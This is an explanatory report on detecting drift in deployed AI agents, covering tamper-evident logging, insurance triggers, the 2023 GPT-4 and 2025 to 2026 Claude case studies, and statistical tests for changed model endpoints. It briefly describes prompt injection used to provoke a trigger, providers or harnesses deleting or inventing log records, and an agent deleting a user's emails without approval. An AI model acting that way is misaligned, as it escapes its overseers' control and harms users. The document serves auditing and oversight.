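# Verifiable triggers for detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents

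## What a drift trigger is and what it needs to be verifiable

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act on real systems, for example by sending mail or editing files. A drift trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding from recorded signals whether an agent has departed from its expected behaviour. If the answer is yes, an agreed consequence follows, such as the operator suspending the agent or an insurer paying out. The trigger is verifiable if someone who trusts neither the agent nor the company that runs it can check the finding.

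*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) explains its scheme using an email assistant that may write only to recipients on a list. In the simplest version, the list holds one address, alice@example.com. The provider, which operates the agent and answers for its behaviour, promises customers that the assistant will keep to the list. Suppose it does so for months, and then a customer finds that it sent a message to someone not on the list. The customer has a complaint, but whether anyone can establish drift depends on what the customer and the provider agreed beforehand.

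### Four things called drift

The model may have changed. A provider often rents its language model from a supplier under a product name, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that behaviour may shift while that name stays the same. The assistant's instructions and list would be unchanged, but a different model would be interpreting them.

An agent's configuration can also change, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), tools and permissions. For example, someone might edit one line of the prompt so that "only" becomes "preferably". Configuration changes are the easiest to detect. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source governance software that computes a fingerprint over 18 fields of an agent's definition, including the prompt, model name, tools and access level. If even one byte of any field changes, the fingerprint changes and the software sends the case to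 a human reviewer.

The comparison is only as good as its baseline, the recorded or promised behaviour that later behaviour is compared with. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that lost three of its six specified personas when it was moved to a new development environment. Three unspecified personas, apparently created by an AI assistant in that environment, had replaced them before any user interacted with the system. A baseline recorded at first deployment would have made the wrong personas the standard.

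Quadri also lists what the fingerprint misses: a new model version behind an old name, and changes in the environment, where a tool returns different data or the documents that the agent searches have changed. For example, the email assistant would misdirect its mail if the company directory began to return a wrong address for Alice. The fingerprint also misses changes in the agent's memory. Hua and colleagues report that an agent deleted emails of a safety director at Meta without her approval. By her account, the agent lost her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history.

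The remaining case is behaviour that changes while the model, configuration, environment and memory stay the same. A fixed model with the same inputs draws its answers from a fixed distribution, so the explanation must be chance, a shift in what users ask for, or a change that nobody recorded. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell drift from ordinary random variation unless the provider keeps versioned snapshots of the tools, memory and policies in force. The distinction matters legally because the EU AI Act attaches duties to a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. On the paper's reading, choosing tools from a documented and tested catalogue is not a substantial modification, learning after deployment may be one, and unplanned drift is the hardest case.

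*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes another classification, which distinguishes semantic drift (output strays from the task's intent), coordination drift (agents that work together begin to conflict) and behavioural drift (new strategies appear). These categories come from a theoretical analysis of 342 projected cases, so they are useful as vocabulary but don't show how often each kind of drift occurs.

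### Drift and a single violation

Behavioural drift is a lasting departure from the baseline, whatever its cause. If an assistant may message only listed addresses, a single message to an unlisted address is a violation. A verifier can establish that violation with the execution trace of one session (the ordered record of tool calls, their arguments, their results and the permissions given) and a predicate, a program that reads the trace and returns "satisfied" or "violated". Establishing drift requires traces from many sessions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running the same tasks repeatedly to measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, and setting the threshold for drift at the edge of that range. If two messages in ten thousand went to unlisted addresses last quarter and forty in ten thousand do now, the assistant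 has probably drifted. A rise from two to three would be almost no evidence of drift.

Drift and policy violations can each occur without the other. The assistant might start sending Alice five times as many messages, all of them permitted. To detect this sort of change, *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, compares an agent's tool use with its past pattern for the same goal. It treats a deviation as a risk factor to escalate rather than a policy breach.

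Drift need not be continuous either. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift within one run as the step up to which the agent's actions match some faithful way of doing the task, and from which the rest match none. The agent may still take correct actions for a while after that step, sometimes by accident, so a trigger that requires ten bad actions in a row could miss an agent that has clearly drifted.

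### From event to consequence

Suppose the provider agrees to pay a customer whenever the assistant sends a message to an unlisted address. Before the customer is paid, someone has to record the message, store the record, apply a rule to it and give a verdict, and somebody can cheat at each step.

A customer who stands to gain from the trigger event can provoke it by planting an instruction in a document that the assistant will read (prompt injection). Hua and colleagues accept such claims as valid, since an agent should keep to its policy whatever text it meets. That is reasonable for a promise about conduct, but it lets the beneficiary produce the signal. The provider can also provoke the event in its own sessions and so empty the fund before real customers claim. The agent may also send the message through a general-purpose command line, where the trace shows a command and perhaps no recipient.

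The agent's record is normally written by the harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model did the audit by reading the source code, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no such record. Records can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. A rejected call does no damage, but if a harness failed to record a sent email in the same way, there would be no evidence in the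 record that it was sent.

It helps to have a second system record the same actions. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness and compared it with the harness's record in both directions. On runs for which they had fixed every rule beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. For email, the mail gateway is the natural place to keep the second record because every outgoing message must pass through it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed teaching example in which the agent's log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the gateway's record shows four.

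Zhao and colleagues also prove that the provider's own log can never show that an agent kept to its policy. If every message in the log is allowed, the assistant may have sent nothing else, or it may have sent another message that nobody logged. A rule that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot soundly conclude that the agent complied. A violation can be shown with just one authenticated message and a complete list of permissions that does not cover it. A trigger can therefore give good proof of a violation when it fires, but its silence is very little proof of compliance.

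The record must stay intact after it is written. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, and a provider that runs the database can delete any record. Records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured silent losses of 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to a ledger at once and 31.32% when eight did.

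Cryptography makes later changes detectable, and three tools recur. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from any data; changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same one. Hashes can form a chain. Hua and colleagues compute

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ)),

where H is the hash function, Tₙ is the nth record and ‖ joins two strings, so an edit to the third record changes every fingerprint from there on. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text and that anyone with the matching public key can check. To make a hash commitment is to publish the fingerprint early and hand over the data only in a dispute, when anyone can recompute it and compare.

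None of this ensures that a record is true. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Security also depends on who holds the keys and the fingerprints. Quadri's chain relies on a single secret key, and anyone holding that key could forge the chain. Hua and colleagues tested a fraud in their own system in which the provider deleted a forbidden file write before committing to the session's trace. The claim of fraud failed when judged by the committed trace alone, but succeeded when the user filed a signed checkpoint, a fingerprint of the records so far that the recording software sends to the user after each step. Even this assumes that the provider installed the recording software unaltered, which hardware attestation (a processor's signed statement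 of what code it loaded) is meant to verify.

The rule can also change. For example, a provider could add the stranger's address to the list after the complaint arrives. Hua and colleagues prevent this by publishing hashes of the predicate and its parameters (in this case, the list) before any session starts. Zhao and colleagues ask for more to be fixed before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the method of deciding.

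A verifier then applies the rule, but could take a bribe or stall. Hua and colleagues assume the verifier is honest and let the user withdraw a claim after ten days without a verdict. As an alternative, they mention a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone ran the check correctly without revealing the private trace.

Missing evidence makes a violation harder to verify. Zhao and colleagues allow a third answer, "undecidable", and consider it an error to report a violation merely because a server lost its log. A yes-or-no trigger has to resolve missing evidence against one side. Hua and colleagues resolve it against the provider, who loses the claim unless it delivers a matching trace within three days. This gives the provider a strong reason to keep good records. But as they acknowledge, a payout does not by itself prove that the agent misbehaved, so a regulator who counted payouts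 as evidence of drift would sometimes include cases where the provider had only lost its records.

### Parametric cover and basis risk

The consequence of a trigger may be an alert, a suspension or a payment, which a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) can make automatically. Insurers have long used parametric cover, which pays an agreed amount when a measurement such as wind speed crosses a threshold, without assessing the actual loss. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) states this condition formally, using a measured index Z and a threshold z₀. The policyholder receives nothing when Z ≤ z₀, however large the loss.

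This simplicity creates basis risk. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) describes this risk for farmers, who may receive money in a year without losses and none in a year with them. Similarly, the email trigger fires when the assistant sends a harmless note to an unlisted colleague, but not when it sends the whole payroll file to Alice, who is on the list. According to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond Triggers*, a trigger tied to the sponsor's actual losses carries the least basis risk but can take months or years to settle, while a parametric trigger takes days.

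Insurers also want an outsider to do the measuring. Insurance Journal (2017) names the US weather agency NOAA for hurricanes and the US Geological Survey for earthquakes. It says their independence removes subjectivity from the payout and eases concern about moral hazard, the temptation to run risks or cause losses that someone else will pay for. *Parametric Disaster Insurance*, from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, adds that a fixed payment leaves the insured with a reason to limit the damage. These arguments apply only partly to agents, because no policyholder can cause a hurricane, but a customer can get an agent to send an email by wording a message carefully.

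### The required properties

Each opportunity to cheat or err along the way implies a property that a verifiable trigger should have.

| Property | What it demands of the email trigger | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, reproducible rule | Any two verifiers with the same trace and list reach the same answer | Rule, verdict |
| Complete record | Every message that left the company appears | Record |
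| Tamper evidence | An outsider can detect a deleted or edited entry | Storage |
| Independence from the judged party | Someone other than the provider writes a deciding record and gives the verdict | Record, verdict |
| Timeliness | Commitments precede any chance to edit; the verdict comes while action still helps | Storage, verdict |
| Known error rates | Someone has measured how often the rule flags permitted mail and misses forbidden mail | Rule |
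| Difficulty of influencing the signal | Neither customer nor provider can profit by provoking a message | Event |
| Low basis risk | Payments mostly coincide with real harm | Consequence |

A designer cannot maximise all of these at once. In one task from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Hua and colleagues used to test their predicates, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and includes her address in the request. The agent does so, but the predicate reports a violation because the address is missing from the structured list and the predicate does not interpret conversation. This strictness makes its verdicts reproducible but causes a false alarm here.

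The most common false alarms occurred when the user had given permission only in plain language. Across three benchmarks, the predicates flagged 20 of 298 violation-free runs (6.7%). With more detailed recording, they flagged 22, and 15 of those were of this kind. The rate is specific to these benchmarks and would be higher in an office whose staff constantly dictate new addresses.

A second language model could read the conversation and classify the email to the wife as permitted, but two verifiers might then disagree about the same trace, and a dishonest party could write messages meant to sway the model. It is better to have the harness prompt the user to approve the exact recipient and record the answer as data, so the rule can still be checked mechanically. The user then has to click each time, and Zhao and colleagues warn that people who must approve every action may come to approve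 without looking. To reduce the number of prompts, one approval can cover a defined batch of actions.

A steady rate of false alarms does less harm when detecting drift than when detecting a single violation, because the baseline includes it too. If the rule wrongly flags about one clean session in fifteen every month, a jump to one in five still means that something has changed. The change may be that users have started typing addresses instead of adding them to the list.

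## Two changes in deployed models, ChatGPT in 2023 and Claude in 2025

By July 2023 many regular ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, its strongest model, had become worse. That month Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compares March and June 2023 snapshots (dated, frozen versions) of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They sent the same questions to both snapshots of each model through OpenAI's API, which lets other software query a model, with the randomness setting near its minimum. Their October revision covers eight tasks.

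| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
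| Easy programming problems (50) | Ran as delivered and passed | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Agent searching Wikipedia | Exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical exam | Correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

Some scores rose and others fell, and several of GPT-4's largest changes were in the form of its answers. The prime-number prompt included an instruction to think step by step. In March the model followed it, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote about four, little more than "No". The Wikipedia agent's improvement was also partly due to form, because its harness accepted replies only in a set format. In one example, the March model correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the harness could not parse the reply and returned an error.

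Average scores also hid changes. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the medical exam barely moved, yet 27.9% of its answers changed between March and June. A rule that compares answers one by one would catch this if it allowed for chance variation, which Chen and colleagues measured on the opinion survey by running it twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between runs, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, whereas 27% differed between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats these reruns as the closest published counterpart of its own null test, which measures how far a result moves when nothing has changed.

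### Changed habits or lost ability

The July version of the study had only four tasks, and all 500 numbers in its prime-number test were prime. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could score well on this test by always answering "yes". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". In most cases neither model did the arithmetic. The March model would list the divisors to check and then state that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour through fine-tuning (further training after the main training run), and that the study gave no evidence that the model had lost an ability.

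They also pointed out that the code test checked only whether the reply ran as it stood, not whether the code was correct. The June models had begun to wrap their code in formatting marks that stopped it from running.

Chen and colleagues addressed both points in their revision. After they stripped out the text that was not code, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the objection about code was correct. They also added 500 composite numbers to the primality test. Their breakdown of the June answers implies that GPT-4 was right about 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes, which is the fixed guessing that Narayanan and Kapoor described. But the March model scored 84% on the balanced set, compared with the 50% that a model would score by always guessing "prime".

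The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and half or more are even. The March GPT-4 could apparently identify the easy ones and guessed on the rest. So between March and June it lost some ability to identify easy composites, which is much less than the ability to test for primes.

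Whether this change counts as drift depends on what the provider promised. If a company pipes a model's code straight into another program, the formatting marks break its product, and "runs as delivered" is the right signal. The same signal would be wrong for an insurance policy against loss of programming skill. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt.

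In one of the tests added in the revision, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June model still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, so a trigger built on that score would have fired over a change in capitalisation. It's safer to keep the raw answers and score them both as delivered and after cleaning, on questions whose correct answers are mixed.

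### A trigger for 2023

An outsider could have detected the change in GPT-3.5 with the opinion survey. Suppose a customer had asked all 1,506 questions every day under the model's undated name, which OpenAI could point at a newer version, and had set a trigger to fire when more than 15% of the answers differed from those of March. If 7% of answers change by chance alone, the sampling error on that many questions is about 0.7 percentage points, so the threshold is about twelve sampling errors above the normal rate. The 7% comes from a single rerun, so a careful customer would repeat the rerun before fixing the threshold. The trigger would have fired on the day OpenAI switched the name to the June version. An insurer could have run the same questions itself, without trusting the customer's log or needing OpenAI's help.

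The less often a model is measured, the less precisely a change can be dated. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, found one abrupt change between March and April and another between June and July. In the first, ChatGPT's score on one reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% to 48.20%. Customers could avoid such changes by requesting a dated snapshot, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept each one for only a few months. The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

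Fine-tuning normally alters a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a fingerprint of the model's weights would probably have changed in 2023. The change would have shown that the version was new, but not whether it was worse.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models got worse without a version change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the causes were all in the infrastructure that ran the models, so a fingerprint of the weights could have stayed the same throughout.

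On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to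 all three platforms by 18 September.

On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so the answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

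The remaining fault began on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). A model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws from the likeliest. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped on TPUs, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the sampling code to fix the underlying mismatch, in which some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. Believing that they had removed the cause, they took the workaround out. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. A fast approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku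 3.5, suspected it for Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, and reversed the change between 4 and 12 September. It did not publish the share of traffic affected by this fault or by the corrupted output.

### Why the tests missed it

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and deployed to a small group first. These tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

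The company also blamed noisy evaluations. As a rough calculation, suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 points, and a tester would need about 250,000 questions before that drop was twice the sampling error. With 16% misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions would be enough. But for the first three weeks of this fault, an average over ordinary questions is a poor signal however many questions the tester asks, because sticky routing may send almost all of one account's requests to bad servers, or almost none.

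More specific rules could have fired sooner. A check that short requests never reach long-context servers would have caught the routing error on 5 August, at the first misrouted request, but only Anthropic had the routing records needed to run it. A customer could have detected the corrupted output by searching its own logs for Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, excluding translation work. That check would have fired as soon as the characters appeared, possibly on 25 August. To persuade an insurer, the customer would also need answers signed by the provider, because logs are easy to alter.

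The compiler bug was harder to catch from outside. But according to the postmortem, neither it nor the corrupted output affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's services. A customer could therefore have sent the same questions to the same model on two platforms and looked for differences in the answers, without a baseline from before the fault. Anthropic's engineers could make a more direct comparison, because the faulty operation returned correct results on ordinary processors.

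Outsiders otherwise depended on the company's notices. The software developer Simon Willison quoted an early one in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. It covered only 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted another, which said the month-long Sonnet 4 fault affected "a small percentage" of requests. The company gave the figures of 16% and 30% in its postmortem on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began. The "small percentage" may well have been accurate as an average over the month, but a customer whose payout depended on the worst hour would have had no way to check.

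Anthropic then built evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, and committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate token search with an exact one. The continuous tests matter most for routing errors, which do not show up when engineers test a correctly configured server directly.

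### Claude Code in 2026

The best documented later episode affected the harness. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its postmortem of 23 April 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints to three changes in its coding products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
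- On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. A broader set of tests later included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the length limit. The memory bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions engineers tried. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, slow its rollouts, and have more staff use the same build as customers.

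InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the API nor the model weights were affected. A customer who tested the model directly through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong while Claude Code was failing. A fingerprint of the agent's configuration would have caught the new prompt on 16 April, and also the new effort setting if it covered that field. However, it would also have flagged every harmless edit.

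Users had their own evidence in the traces of what the agent did on their machines. A week before the postmortem, the Czech commentary *Zdá se vám, že "zhloupl" váš chatbot?* (Bruno, 2026) reported that Claude had gone from reading almost seven related files before an edit to two at most, and credited the data to Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD. This account is second-hand, and it says Anthropic lowered the effort setting without an announcement, whereas Anthropic says it explained the change in a dialog inside the product. Still, the number of files read before an edit is a good candidate for a trigger because users can have a program count it from the trace without the provider's help. A fall in the count doesn't by itself show that the code got worse, since an agent might learn to find the right file sooner, so the trigger would work better alongside a measure of failed edits.

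A provider's own investigation can also be incomplete. OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, investigated similar complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October 2025 that the team had found several smaller problems but no conclusive large one. By the developer's own account in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traced a further fault to a 1 October release and reported it, with a reproduction and benchmarks, only in January 2026.

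## Statistical tests that detect a changed model from its answers

An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers can still gather strong evidence that it has changed. A simple start is to compare two rounds of survey answers, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-3.5. A statistical test then calculates how often a difference that large would arise if the same model had given both sets of answers. Before running the test, the auditor chooses a significance level α, the false alarm rate they will accept. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change.

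### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting changes in models that many companies host. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, for example, and a company that sells access to one may cut its costs by quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision). The auditor compares answers from a reference, such as a downloaded copy, with answers from the company's endpoint, the address that receives requests for the model. To look for drift, the auditor would use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

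Even an unchanged model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the test needs a measure of distance between two collections of texts. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the reference P, z and z′ are answers from the endpoint Q to the same prompt, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. The preferred k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 60%. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if both answered "yes" equally often.

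With this k, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. It therefore misses a change that affects only which tokens appear together. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the measure works with few answers.

Chance produces some distance even when the model hasn't changed, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recompute the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If one model wrote all the answers, the original MMD should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original, and the auditor reports a difference if the p-value is below α.

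In simulations, the researchers had the model continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and drew an average of ten answers per snippet. The test's median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could detect fine-tuning on code even though none of the prompts involved code, which suggests that an auditor does not need to guess what a provider has changed.

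In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, using a 1% significance level. To be fair to the companies, it flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. It flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost at most a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

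A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. Across pairs of providers, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies on a coding test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that different serving software can produce a large distance even when the model is the same. This is a reason to take a drift trigger's baseline from the endpoint itself, so that a constant difference in software cancels out.

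### Cheaper tests

If the auditor can run the reference model, one answer per prompt from the endpoint may be enough. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares this answer with typically 100 from the auditor's own copy. The test scores each answer by how highly the copy ranks the chosen token. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's scores. Auditors outside the company can't use this test on a proprietary model because they have no copy to run.

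Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and request one token of output. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process them in batches with other people's. So the method averages each token's log probability over several requests and computes

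S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again gives the p-value.

The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They had no way to confirm these changes. Of the providers they contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

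*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are tied as the most likely start of the answer. At temperature zero, the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token even after a small change to the weights. With a border input, tiny variations in the computation determine which of the tied tokens is chosen, so both appear over several requests. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change goes to infinity at a tie and to zero elsewhere.

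To find ties, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later check sends five of these prompts, three times each. One prompt would be too few, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to return either of two tokens will return the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand, if they are independent.

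In live monitoring, the team also required a change to last at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

Both papers test their methods on small open models with deliberate changes, and estimate the cost of hourly monitoring using OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

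| Method | Benchmark | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 2025 | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 2025 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing, temperature zero | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The 2025 and 2026 rows are only roughly comparable because the two benchmarks use different models. The team that proposed the new methods also built the benchmarks. The accuracy advantage of log probabilities over algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is far too large for that to matter.

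The newest test is meant for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models differ in which options they pick most often, even when asked to choose at random. The auditor collects 50 answers per prompt and compares their frequencies with 1,000 stored answers from the official source. The paper tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models. For the four models whose costs it examined, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But for some models the test also rejected endpoints where only the configuration had changed.

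An alarm from any of these tests shows only that the answers have changed. That justifies a full evaluation, as Chauvin's group recommends, but not an insurance payment.

### Why daily testing needs a different threshold

A test with α at 5% gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If an auditor repeats it every day with fresh answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. With α at 1%, the chance is still 97% after a year. If the auditor reuses one stored baseline and it is unrepresentative, it can cause false alarms on many days.

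The log-probability study covered almost 43 endpoint-years of hourly data, or about 375,000 comparisons, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have given about 3,750 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead flagged a change only when the score rose 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule is sensible for research, but an insurer would want to know its error rate, which the paper does not establish.

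*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a method called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new observation that the model has drifted. The odds are set so that, without drift, the stake cannot grow on average. The stake, which is the running product of the bets' returns, is then an e-process, and by Ville's inequality its probability of ever reaching 1/α without drift is at most α. For example, if α is 1% and the stake had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, the auditor could stop at that moment and end with more than 1 on average, which the odds rule out. The bound holds however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop.

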